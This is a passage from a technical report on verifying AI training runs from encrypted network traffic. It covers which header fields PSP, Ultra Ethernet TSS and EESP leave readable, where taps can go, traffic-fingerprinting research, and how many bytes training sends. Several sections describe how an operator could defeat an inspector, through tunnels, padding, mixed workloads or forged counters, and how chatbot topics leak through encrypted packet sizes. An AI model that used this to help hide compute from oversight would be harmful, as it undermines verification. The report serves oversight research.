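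PSP also has a "crypt offset", the number of bytes that the sender leaves readable at the start of the protected data. The receiver can still detect any change to those bytes. On the RoCEv2 packet, an offset of 20 bytes would expose the original UDP header and the transport header, including the operation type, queue pair and sequence number, but keep the gradients encrypted. Linux sets the offset to zero, and its PSP code wraps TCP connections rather than RoCEv2. The PSP row in the table therefore describes what the format allows, not a known deployment.

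### Ultra Ethernet can label a whole job

Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI and scientific computing networks, has an optional encryption layer called the transport security sublayer (TSS). The TSS header is 12 or 16 bytes long, and all of it is readable (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025). Its main fields are a 24-bit number identifying the "secure domain", an optional 32-bit number identifying the sender, and a 48-bit counter that goes up with every packet the network card sends.

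A secure domain is a group of network cards that share a key. In the simplest arrangement in the specification, each computing job has its own domain, and every card working on the job uses that domain's number. If an operator set up a training run this way, the same number would appear on every TSS packet the run sent between cards, and an inspector with enough taps could list the run's cards without decrypting anything. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that IPsec works largely independently of which job the traffic belongs to, so it offers no similar identifier.

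The operator assigns these numbers, so the inspector cannot rely on them as strong evidence. The specification also allows several jobs to share a domain, so an operator could put a training run and a chat service in the same one without violating the protocol.

Like PSP, TSS has a setting for where encryption begins. The TSS header is followed by a 12-byte delivery header with connection and sequence numbers, then a header of up to 44 bytes that describes the operation. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting as a trade-off between leaking information and keeping the network visible to its operators. For the most secure configuration, the specification recommends exposing only the TSS header.

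Leaving Ultra Ethernet's other headers unencrypted would reveal more than the headers on an unencrypted RoCEv2 link do. In RoCEv2, only the first packet of a write carries the destination memory address. Ultra Ethernet packets may arrive in any order, so each one carries the job number and the full memory address.

The TSS counter returns to zero when the operator installs a new key. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a key is safe for between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. A 400 Gb/s card sending full-size packets would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in about half an hour. A one-bit key number in the header changes at the same time as the counter resets, so someone tapping the link can recognise the reset. Cards can also derive fresh keys automatically as the counter rises, which reduces how often it needs to restart.

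The header layout appears stable. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) list a clarification of how TSS prepares its initialization vectors but no change to the header.

### The IETF's draft successor to ESP

ESP packets have no version number, which makes the protocol hard to update. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026) proposes a replacement that would also cover the uses Google intended for PSP. The proposal is still a draft, and ESP would remain valid alongside it.

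EESP leaves both the SPI and a new 16-bit Session ID unencrypted. The draft uses the Session ID to divide one encrypted association into up to 65,536 smaller streams, each with its own key and packet count. A sender might use a separate stream for each processor core or each route through the network. An observer could then partly separate the traffic that an IPsec tunnel mixes together, although nothing in the packet would identify what each stream was for.

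The sequence number grows to 64 bits and is sent in full, so an observer would no longer have to track how often it wraps. The number stops an attacker from recording packets and sending them again, but the draft lets the two ends omit it where another protocol already prevents this, and gives data centers as the example. A sender may also skip numbers, so if the count rises by 20,000, an inspector who trusts the sender to follow the draft knows only that it sent at most 20,000 packets.

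EESP also has a crypt offset, with a maximum of 252 bytes. An offset of 24 bytes would expose a RoCEv2 packet's protocol type, UDP header and transport header. The offset can change from one packet to the next, so the sender could use 40 bytes for the first packet of a write to reveal the write's total length as well. If the sender used 40 bytes for every packet, each later packet would expose 16 bytes of gradients, because it has no length field in that position.

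The two ends must agree on a maximum crypt offset beforehand, and the receiver must drop any packet whose offset exceeds it. This limit would be a useful safeguard for an operator who agreed to leave some fields readable for an inspector. Klassert and colleagues kept the Session ID and the crypt offset in their August 2026 version.

### Measuring a transfer without the key

Suppose the operator protects the 64 MiB transfer with ESP in transport mode. The inspector doesn't have the key but knows from the standards how long each header is. The calculation has three steps:

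1. Each packet is 4,194 bytes long. Subtracting 98 bytes of headers, trailers and checksums leaves 4,096 bytes of data.
2. The clear sequence number runs from, say, 5,000,001 to 5,016,384, so there were 16,384 packets.
3. Multiplying the two gives 67,108,864 bytes, exactly 64 MiB.

A simpler device that only adds up packet lengths would count 68,714,512 bytes, about 2.4% too many. That error is negligible for judging whether a pod sends out gigabytes or terabytes.

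The packet lengths also show where the transfer begins, because the first packet of the write has the extra 16-byte header and is 4,210 bytes long. Software often cuts a large transfer into several writes, and each would start with a longer packet. Hoefler and colleagues explain that Ultra Ethernet fills every packet of a message except the last. With 4,096-byte payloads, a 10,000-byte message would go out as two full packets and one with a 1,808-byte payload. An observer who can isolate that message learns its exact size.

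Lost packets cause an inspector to overcount the data sent over an encrypted link. On an unencrypted RoCEv2 link, a resent packet has the same sequence number as the original, so the inspector can leave it out of the total. Under ESP, PSP or TSS, the resent packet gets a new unencrypted sequence number or initialization vector and looks like new data. RoCEv2 cards may resend everything after the missing packet, which would make the overcount larger on a congested network.

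The unencrypted counters are also less trustworthy than the lengths. The operator's hardware writes the counter at one end and checks it at the other, so an operator who modified both ends could set it to any number. A tap can count packets and measure their lengths without relying on the hardware at either end. It can still count dummy data as real, though, and EESP refers users who want to hide their traffic pattern to IP-TFS, a standard for sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate.

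### What tunnelling takes away

Suppose three pairs of GPUs exchange data through one IPsec tunnel at the same time. They send 64 MiB, 20 MiB and 1 MiB, which take 16,384, 5,120 and 256 packets. In transport mode, an observer could tell the transfers apart by their three pairs of addresses and three SPIs. In the tunnel, the observer sees only one pair of addresses, one SPI and a sequence number that rises by 21,760. The observer can easily work out the total of 85 MiB, but it is hard to tell how much of it each pair sent.

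Some traces of the individual transfers remain. Three packets are 16 bytes longer than the others, which suggests that three writes began. If the transfers happen one after another, the pauses between them may show where each one ends. These clues would be hard to use with thousands of GPUs sending at once.

A tunnel hides the individual cards' addresses. This barely affects a measurement of how much data leaves a pod, because the total is still visible, but it would undermine a test of whether every GPU in fifty racks sends the same amount within the same half-second. For that test, an inspector would need to tap the traffic before it enters the tunnel or after it leaves.

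### Where on the fabric to place the tap

The most informative place to tap is the cable between a network card and its first switch. Everything the card sends or receives over the network crosses this cable, and the inspector knows which card it is even if MACsec hides the IP addresses. However, every card needs its own tap, and NVLink traffic doesn't pass through any of them.

A tap between the GPU and the network card would be on PCIe, before network encryption begins. Hoefler and colleagues note that TSS doesn't cover this part of the path and point to TDISP, the PCIe protection used in confidential computing, to cover it. Where PCIe is unencrypted, a probe there would capture unencrypted gradients however well the operator protected the Ethernet traffic.

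Links between switches carry many cards' traffic, so an inspector needs fewer taps, but each tap may miss most of any one transfer. Ultra Ethernet can send each packet of a transfer by a different route (packet spraying). Under the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026), switches spread packets according to an "entropy value", which is in the UDP source port when the packet has a UDP header. With spraying, this port changes from packet to packet, so it no longer identifies a connection, whereas in PSP it does.

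Hoefler and colleagues illustrate spraying with a small network of 64 cards that has 16 routes between cards in different groups. A tap on one route would record about 1,024 of the 16,384 packets. An observer can use the TSS counter to estimate how many packets the tap missed. If the tap records packets 1,600 and 1,632 from the same card and none in between, the card sent 31 others by routes that avoided the tap. But the counter covers everything the card sends within the secure domain, so the missing packets may have gone to other destinations.

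Plain ESP hides the ports, so a switch that chooses routes by address and port cannot distinguish one transfer from another between the same two cards. The switch sends all their packets along one route, so a tap between the switches records either the whole transfer or none of it.

Ultra Ethernet switches can also shorten packets. When a queue is full, a switch with this optional feature cuts off the payload and forwards the header, prompting the receiver to request the data again. Taps before and after such a switch would record different byte totals even if both worked correctly. An inspector who compares taps to detect tampering would have to allow for this.

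Monitoring the links that leave a pod or a building takes the fewest taps, but operators are also most likely to use tunnels on those links. A tap there shows the total traffic volume in each direction and little about individual GPUs.

### InfiniBand

Public information about encrypting InfiniBand is scarce. MACsec is an Ethernet standard. IPsec and PSP protect IP packets, but GPU traffic on InfiniBand normally has no IP header. InfiniBand can also carry IP traffic, which software could encrypt with IPsec, but direct transfers between GPUs would remain unprotected.

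RoCEv2 reuses InfiniBand's transport protocol largely unchanged, according to Hoefler and colleagues. A tap on an unencrypted InfiniBand link could therefore read the same operation type, queue pair and sequence number as in the RoCEv2 example, along with InfiniBand's own addresses. If an application encrypted its data before handing it to the network card, the card would still send these headers unencrypted. If NVIDIA, the main supplier of InfiniBand equipment, encrypts packets in hardware, an inspector would need the company's description of the format, as with NVLink.

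### What current hardware offers and what operators use

A Broadcom (2026) presentation lists MACsec, PSP and TSS among security options for AI networks, alongside the company's Tomahawk and Jericho switches and its Thor Ultra network card. NVIDIA documents PSP for its ConnectX network cards and BlueField, a network card with its own processors. BlueField's encryption isn't visible from the server, so an inspector couldn't confirm it by examining the server's software.

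TSS runs in network cards and needs no support from switches. Rambus, which sells encryption designs to chipmakers, expects some cards to support only Ultra Ethernet and others to support RoCEv2 as well. Cards that support both would need IPsec as well as TSS, and possibly MACsec. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* also predicts that the two transports will coexist for some time, so a single cluster could contain several of the formats in the table.

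Product labels are weak evidence that a card can encrypt. The reference page *Ultra Ethernet* describes AMD's Pollara 400 card as "Ultra Ethernet ready" and as having many of the standard's features, but TSS is optional, so a card could carry the label without supporting TSS.

Google provides the clearest documented case of actual use. Hassas Yeganeh writes that the company encrypts almost all its data in transit, and that doing so in software took about 0.7% of its processing power. Google used PSP to move the work to its network cards and free that processing power. The figure refers to remote procedure calls, which are requests that programs on different machines send one another, so it doesn't establish that gradients between accelerators also travel under PSP. Before relying on a particular unencrypted header field, an inspector would need to find out which protocol and settings each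 cluster uses, and could partly verify this by reading the headers on the cable.

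## What can be inferred from encrypted traffic by size and timing alone?

Researchers who analyse encrypted traffic usually train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and then measure how often it labels new traffic correctly. Most of this research covers web browsing, and a newer branch covers chatbot use. Very little of it covers AI clusters, so an inspector would have to judge which results apply to them.

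### How to build a traffic classifier

The best-studied case is website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper uses the metadata of an encrypted connection to identify the web page someone is visiting. Researchers usually test it on Tor, an anonymity network that passes each user's traffic through three relays. Tor sends everything in cells of about 512 bytes, so packet length reveals almost nothing. An eavesdropper near the user knows who is browsing but must identify the page from only the number, order and timing of the cells.

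The eavesdropper builds the classifier in four steps:

1. Visit each page of interest many times and save a trace of each visit, meaning the time, size and direction of every packet.
2. Turn each trace into a list of numbers, called features. Examples are the number of packets in each direction and the number of bursts.
3. Train the classifier on most of the traces, adjusting it until it usually matches the features to the right page.
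4. Test it on traces that it did not see during training.

For years, identifying websites from encrypted traffic depended mostly on skill in choosing features. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) describes an early attack on Tor that relied on how often each packet length occurred. It identified only 3% of visits among 775 sites because Tor's cells are all the same length. In 2011, other researchers reached 55% on the same recordings with better features, and later attacks passed 90% on other sets of sites.

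One of those later attacks, CUMUL, keeps a running total of packet lengths, counting outgoing packets as positive and incoming ones as negative. If a user sends one cell, receives three and sends another, the totals are 512, 0, −512, −1,024 and −512. Over thousands of cells, these totals trace a curve whose shape differs from page to page.

Sirinam and Juarez used a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design best known for recognising images, to identify websites from little more than the sequence of packet directions. The network learned which patterns mattered, so they didn't have to design features by hand. Trained on 95 sites with 1,000 traces each, it identified 98.3% of visits correctly.

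### Closed-world and open-world tests

That 98.3% comes from a closed-world test, in which every trace belongs to one of the sites the classifier trained on. In an open-world test, the user may visit any site, and the classifier has to recognise the few that the eavesdropper is monitoring and reject the rest. An inspector would nearly always face the open-world case, because nobody has a list of every program an operator might run.

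Researchers score open-world tests by precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases found. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pods are secretly training a model, and a classifier flags 25 pods, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 72% (18 of 25) and its recall is 90% (18 of 20). Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything examined. If only two pods were training, the same number of false alarms would lower precision to about 20%.

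Sirinam and Juarez's 2018 neural network had 99% precision and 94% recall against a background of 20,000 unmonitored sites. Critics doubted that such results would hold outside the laboratory, where people open several pages at once and network delays vary. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang tested this by running a Tor relay for *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026). They used real users' traffic as the background, without recording addresses or destinations, and their own visits to about a hundred chosen pages as the targets. The neural network still reached 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall at a base rate of 9%, even though its training and test traces came from different networks.

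Two of their findings matter for where an inspector places a tap. First, the relay could read a number that separates one page load from another, whereas someone tapping the user's own line would see the page loads mixed together. An inspector tapping an IPsec tunnel would have the same problem. Second, the team examined a newer Tor feature that splits a page load over two routes. A relay on one route found only 52% of the monitored visits at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This rose to 88% when the relay had a speed advantage and so carried more of the traffic. Packet spraying on Ultra Ethernet can split a transfer over many more than two routes, so a classifier relying on a single tap between switches would probably do badly.

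### Chatbots

Chatbot traffic reveals more than most web traffic because many services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, so the size of each encrypted packet shows the token's length. Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, trained three kinds of classifier, and tested them on unseen versions of the question. Their score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the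 28 models, and the lowest score for any model was 71%.

Size usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, size alone gave a score of 100%, and timing alone gave 64%. Traffic from models that sent many tokens in each message was harder to interpret, although some of these models still leaked information.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper could find conversations about money laundering if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. For 17 models, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of them with no false alarms. For eight of the 17, the eavesdropper could find half, still with no false alarms. For the other nine, including GPT-4.1 mini, finding half would make about nine in ten alarms, or more, false. They extrapolated these figures from a much more balanced test set and advise reading them conservatively. Some providers have since added padding.

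These results apply almost directly to a tap on the link between a data center and the outside world, because users' conversations cross that link. The operator would also have a good reason to object to the tap, since an inspector who recorded every packet might learn what customers were discussing, even though the agreement was only about training. *Detecting Shadow AI* raises a similar objection to companies analysing their employees' AI traffic. A device that reported only hourly totals would avoid the problem, because totals don't include the lengths of individual tokens.

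### Agents and model identity

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, have more distinctive traffic than chatbots. An agent that makes an image, for example, sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues divided agent traffic into short time slices and gave a CNN the number of packets and bytes in each. The CNN identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 when it had trained on all the agents in the test. The median score stayed above 0.80 when they added agents it hadn't trained on.

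Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each one the same 60 prompts 100 times, producing 60,000 exchanges in total. Their classifier identified the correct model 97.7% of the time. It easily distinguished two models built on the same base, and its most common error was to confuse two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises the whole serving system, including its software and typical phrasing, and not the model's architecture alone.

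They also retrained the classifier on one type of feature at a time, using a smaller sample. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Features used | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| All 168 features | 95.7% |
| Bursts (runs of packets in one direction) | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% |

Volume did poorly because the classifier was comparing similar outputs from ten models answering the same questions. Volume should work much better for telling text from gradients, which differ in size by orders of magnitude.

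The benchmark also shows how easily a classifier loses accuracy when conditions change. As a simple countermeasure, Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around the prompts without changing the task, which cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. In another experiment, the classifier had to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on. It was right 83% of the time when the agents were organised in the same way in training and testing. Accuracy fell to 52%, without any attempt to hide the task, when the classifier trained on agents that talked directly to one another and was tested on agents that worked through a central planner, or the reverse.

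All of these tests were closed-world, and the team captured the traffic on its own equipment, so ordinary internet delays played little part.

### Federated learning

Chatbot studies are about inference. The closest laboratory work on training is about federated learning, in which phones or other devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and the devices train it and send back updates. An eavesdropper repeatedly sees a download, a quiet period and an upload. The size of the upload depends on the model. At four bytes per weight, a model with 10 million weights produces an update of about 40 MB.

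Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, tried to distinguish CNNs from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older design for sequences such as sensor readings, by their network traffic. Their best classifier was right every time, but the test had only 23 recordings, and the server and all the devices were programs on a single PC.

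A follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), used three different devices on a real Wi-Fi network. In a closed-world test, using about five minutes of traffic at a time, it achieved F1 scores of 0.99 for recognising CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs. The scores fell to 0.91 and 0.88 when the test included unfamiliar architectures. In both studies, the CNNs worked on images and the RNNs on sequences, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the task.

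*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) used a 5G mobile network instead and added transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A 5G eavesdropper can't see packets but can read the base station's unencrypted scheduling messages, which show how much data each device may send and when. The classifier separated the three families with an F1 score of 0.930. It relied heavily on timing patterns, such as how regular the rounds were and how they changed over time.

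The team also tried the simpler statistics from *FLARE*, adapted to 5G, and concluded that they were not enough to separate the families. The models were small and often had similar numbers of weights, so their updates were similar in size. The simple statistics still scored 0.834, far better than guessing, and 0.877 after the team filled in scheduling messages that its radio receiver had missed. Nearly half of the improvement from 0.834 to 0.930 came from repairing incomplete recordings, and a wired tap that missed few packets would need less repair.

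The open-world test revealed a more serious problem for an inspector. The team set the classifier to reject traffic it could only classify with low confidence, using a threshold meant to keep about 90% of the familiar traffic. It rejected only 11.1% of the unfamiliar traffic and assigned the other 88.9% to one of the three families with confidence above the threshold. A classifier could mislabel an operator's secret workload as harmless in the same way.

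Identifying a model's architecture family is also not very useful in a large AI data center, where most of the big models are transformers. The more relevant result is that an observer can still see the cycle of computing and communicating without access to the content.

### How a cluster differs from a web user

Training traffic repeats more exactly than web traffic because each training step normally makes the same transfers in the same order, whereas a web page's content and advertisements change between visits. The transfers are also far larger. The 64 MiB gradient transfer between two GPUs in the earlier example is more than 400 times the size of the smallest page that Shadbeh and colleagues monitored, which took about 300 cells, or 150 kilobytes.

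Software schedules the transfers, so there are no human pauses, and the network may be less noisy than the internet. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes a training cluster with enough spare network capacity to avoid slowdowns from congestion. But *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that congestion accounted for more than 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs.

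A cluster can run many jobs at once, which makes their traffic harder to separate. In the cluster from the *Stragglers* study, each job had its own GPUs, and large jobs did not share servers. A tap beside a server would therefore usually have recorded one large job at a time, while a tap between switches could have recorded several. An operator who wanted to confuse an inspector could put different jobs on the same server.

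The operator also controls the software that produces the traffic, unlike someone using an ordinary browser or chatbot. The operator can change how a job divides its work, when the job communicates and what else runs beside it. Even a reorganisation that isn't meant to hide anything might defeat a classifier, as it did with the agent teams.

Collecting traces to train the classifier would also be hard, because an inspector can't carry out a thousand frontier training runs the way an eavesdropper can visit a website a thousand times. The inspector would need to use smaller runs, simulations or traces supplied by the operator.

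### Finding training jobs on a working cluster

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using rules about how training works instead of a classifier trained on labelled traces. Their system, LLMPrism, has been running since October 2024 on a large platform that rents GPUs for training language models. The platform's owner doesn't know how customers divide up their work, so it can't easily find out why a job is slow. Its switches can report the start time, duration, size, source and destination of each flow (an individual transfer across the network), and LLMPrism works from those records without reading the payload.

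LLMPrism first groups GPUs into jobs. If GPU A sends data to B, and B sends data to C, all three belong to the same job. The switches can't see traffic inside a server, so one job may at first look like several. For example, the first GPU in each server may communicate only with the first GPUs in other servers, and the second GPUs only with one another. LLMPrism therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

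Next, LLMPrism infers what each pair of GPUs is doing. Some pairs hold successive parts of one model and pass intermediate results in transfers of a constant size. Others hold copies of the same part and combine gradients at the end of each step, in larger exchanges with varying transfer sizes. The gaps between transfers are short within a step and longer between steps, so LLMPrism can also identify where each step ends.

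From one minute of records, it identified the jobs and their division of work with 100% accuracy. It reconstructed timelines with less than 0.3% error. This is much stronger evidence for an inspector than the chatbot studies because it comes from real training on a real cluster.

However, the platform is for training language models, so LLMPrism did not have to distinguish training from inference or scientific computing. The customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. The method also needs readable addresses and a map of which GPUs are in which server. With IPsec in transport mode, the inspector could read the addresses but would still have to work out where each flow began. With MACsec or a tunnel, the inspector would need a tap beside each card.

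### Which inferences might carry over?

None of these studies tested an encrypted link between accelerators. The table shows the nearest evidence for each thing an inspector might want to infer, and the main obstacle on such a link:

| Inference | Nearest evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which accelerators share a job | Jiang and colleagues grouped them correctly | Hidden addresses |
| How long a training step takes | Jiang and colleagues had errors below 0.3% | Several jobs on one link |
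| How large the model is | Federated updates grow with the number of weights | Unknown number format and division of the model |
| Whether a pod is training or serving users | No direct test, though the expected patterns differ | An operator who changes the pattern |
| Which known system is running | Pouryousef and colleagues identified 97.7% of ten chat systems | Traces needed from the same software and settings |
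| Whether a workload is unfamiliar | The *FLINT* classifier rejected 11.1% | No complete list of possible workloads |

The first two inferences seem the most likely to work on encrypted Ethernet, because they depend on which machines communicate with each other and when, which a tap beside each network card would still record. Identifying a particular system seems much less likely to work, because a small change in the operator's software could make the inspector's reference traces useless.

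There is less evidence from inside the server. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes attacks that recorded traffic on unencrypted PCIe and GPU memory buses and related the volumes and addresses to a model's architecture. The *NVBleed* experiments also used unencrypted links. The closest result on an encrypted link is Gu and colleagues' measurement of control-message timing, which did not involve training traffic.

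Researchers could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. They would need only two servers connected by IPsec to record encrypted training and inference traffic over Ethernet and test whether the rules in LLMPrism still work. NVLink would be harder to study. Recording the encrypted packets of a training run like those of Asad and Grunseid would require a hardware tap that, as far as public documents show, nobody has built.

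## What traffic pattern does large-scale training produce?

LLMPrism can recognise training from flow records because the way a run divides its work determines which accelerators exchange data and when. An inspector can use the same facts to estimate, before installing any taps, how many bytes a run has to send. The estimate depends mostly on model size.

### How much data an all-reduce moves

Copies of a model often combine their gradients in a ring, in which each copy sends data only to the next one. With four copies, each cuts its gradient into four quarters, and the exchange has two phases:

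1. Each copy passes a quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that quarter and passes the sum on. After three passes, each copy holds a different quarter of the finished total.
2. The finished quarters travel around the ring for three more passes, until every copy has all four.

Each copy has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. With N copies and a gradient of size S, each copy sends 2(N − 1) pieces of size S/N:

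data sent per copy per step = 2(N − 1)/N × S

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review of accelerator networks, gives the same factor. It is 1 for two copies and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2, so adding copies beyond 64 barely changes how much each one sends.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights, using 64 copies of 64 accelerators each, and each step takes 10 seconds:

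- At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 140 GB.
- Each copy sends 2 × 63/64 × 140 GB, or about 276 GB per step.
- Over 10 seconds, that averages 27.6 GB/s per copy.
- Each accelerator's share is 4.3 GB per step, or 0.43 GB/s.

Each copy also receives as much as it sends. The size of this run is realistic. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-weight model on up to 4,096 GPUs, each processing about 723 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10-second step would cover about 30 million tokens. A developer who used half as many tokens per step would send the same 276 GB about every five seconds, doubling the average rate.

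Four-byte gradients would double the traffic. Switches that add the gradients would roughly halve it, because each copy would send its gradient only once. Copies in the same pod can also combine their gradients before the pod exchanges anything with the outside. Two pods with 32 copies each would then send each other 140 GB per step, and this amount would not change with the number of copies.

Newer models would produce far more traffic. Xu and colleagues list Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights. With the same 64 copies and two-byte gradients, each copy of a model that size would send about 11 TB per step.

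### What tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism add

Running many copies on different examples is called data parallelism. Developers combine it with several ways of dividing each copy among accelerators:

| Method | What each accelerator holds | What it sends | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or of one part | Gradients | Once per step | Scale-out fabric, links between pods |
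| Sharded data parallelism | A slice of the weights that other copies also need | Weights and gradients | Layer by layer | Scale-out fabric or NVLink |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of successive layers | Intermediate results forward, their gradients back | For each small portion of the batch | Scale-out fabric |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | NVLink |
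| Expert parallelism | A few of the experts | Tokens' internal data, out and back | Twice per expert layer | NVLink, or scale-out fabric for large groups |

Tensor parallelism sends the most data of these methods. Xu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, divided among eight accelerators that process 8,192 tokens together. Each accelerator sends 470 MB in one exchange. With two exchanges in each of the model's 126 layers, each accelerator would send about 118 GB in a single forward pass, before any gradients. Developers therefore try to keep this traffic on NVLink. Pipeline parallelism in the same example moves only 268 MB from one group of layers to the next.

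Sharded training uses less memory but sends more data. The software gathers the missing weights before it computes each layer, usually once on the forward pass and again on the backward pass, and then adds up the gradients. In the 70-billion-weight example, each copy would send about 413 GB per step instead of 276 GB, and more if the software processed the batch in portions and gathered the weights again for each portion.

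Gradients can be a small part of the total traffic. *MCCL* (Ferrero et al., 2026) simulated training on 1,024 GPUs. For one stage of the Llama model with 405 billion weights, communication for tensor parallelism took about 34% of the training time, while data parallelism, which exchanges gradients, took less than 1%. For DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, expert parallelism took about 52% and data parallelism about 13%.

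Gradients are easier to pick out on longer links. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a training network that spans several buildings. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, and links between zones have less capacity than links within a zone. An operator on such a network has good reason to keep frequent exchanges between nearby GPUs and send only gradients over the long links. The boundary between pods is therefore a good place to look for gradients, even though it carries much less data than NVLink.

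### Bursts, pauses and synchrony

On a 400 Gb/s port, an accelerator in the example could send its 4.3 GB of gradients in less than a tenth of a second and then have none to send for the rest of the 10-second step. In practice the burst is longer, because the software starts sending gradients for some layers while it is still computing others.

The exchanges also repeat closely from step to step. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) traced a small training run of an 8-billion-weight model on 16 GPUs. Each GPU took part in 202 exchanges per step, but there were only 15 distinct kinds, defined by properties such as size, method and route around the ring. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) exploits the same regularity. Its simulator skips stretches of steady traffic,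 which made the simulation of a GPT training run 120 times faster and changed the transfer times by only 1% on average.

Pipeline traffic also has a recognisable shape. According to *HyGra* (2026), the bandwidth between servers levels off once every pipeline stage is busy, then falls to zero as the last portions of the batch finish.

Jiang and colleagues found 19 training jobs on one 2,880-GPU cluster of a production platform. Gradient transfers there typically ran at 100 to 180 Gb/s, but some switches slowed to 30 to 60 Gb/s during a network problem. Such a slowdown lengthens the burst, and possibly the whole step, without changing how many bytes the model requires. An inspector should therefore expect the volume per step to vary less than the timing.

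Longer pauses come from checkpoints, saved copies of the model and the other data needed to resume training. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan whose designers planned for training a 70-billion-weight model, which would write several terabytes every hour. The storage system handles about 100 GB/s, so a 2 TB checkpoint would take about 20 seconds to save. If training stopped during the save, a tap on the scale-out fabric would record a gap two steps long, while a tap on the storage network would record a burst. Software can save in the background, which would shorten the gap.

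Synchrony across links is harder to explain as ordinary customer traffic. All 4,096 accelerators in the example exchange gradients at about the same point in every step, whereas nothing synchronizes communication among separate copies of a chatbot.

### Measurements from a working cluster

Konishi and colleagues provide some of the few public measurements from a cluster used to develop language models. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a medical project used it to continue training two existing models of about 70 billion weights. The team published traffic figures for two large jobs, taken on each job's busiest server at its busiest moment:

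| Job | Servers | Peak per network port (GB/s) | NVLink per GPU (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 22.6 | 502 |
| B | 32 | 18.9 | 114.5 |

These figures are totals for both directions. Counted the same way, the gradient example averages 0.86 GB/s per accelerator, so job A's peak was about 26 times higher. Konishi and colleagues don't divide the traffic by type, but pipeline traffic, sharding and shorter steps could all raise the rate. When they profiled a separate benchmark, a 175-billion-weight model on 256 GPUs, pipeline transfers took 91% of the communication time and the gradient all-reduce took 4%. Communication time can include waiting, so these percentages don't show how many bytes were sent for each type of traffic.

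The measurements also show that an inspector can't assume every port on a server carries equal traffic. All eight ports on job A's server carried about the same amount, but on job B's server two ports carried about 8 GB/s while the other six carried 18.9 GB/s. A test that required equal traffic would have missed job B.

Each network counter reading covered about a minute, which is long enough to smooth out the bursts. At that resolution, the example run would look like a steady 0.43 GB/s in each direction, with no sign of a 10-second cycle. An inspector could measure total volume from hourly counts, but would need several readings per step to detect the cycle.

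Training can last for weeks, sometimes with interruptions. On this cluster, 13.6% of the jobs using 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of all GPU time, often because someone watching the results decided the run had done enough. The cluster also had 21 faults in three months. A rule requiring two months of uninterrupted bursts would miss a run that stopped and resumed, so an inspector would need to add up the separate periods.

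Some widely cited figures are out of date. Training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, took three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs in 2022. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s over 54 days in 2024, using a network with 40% of the relative capacity between zones of the newer one for 100,000 GPUs. These runs are still useful for checking a formula, but they are a poor guide to the traffic of a current frontier run.

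### What inference traffic looks like beside it

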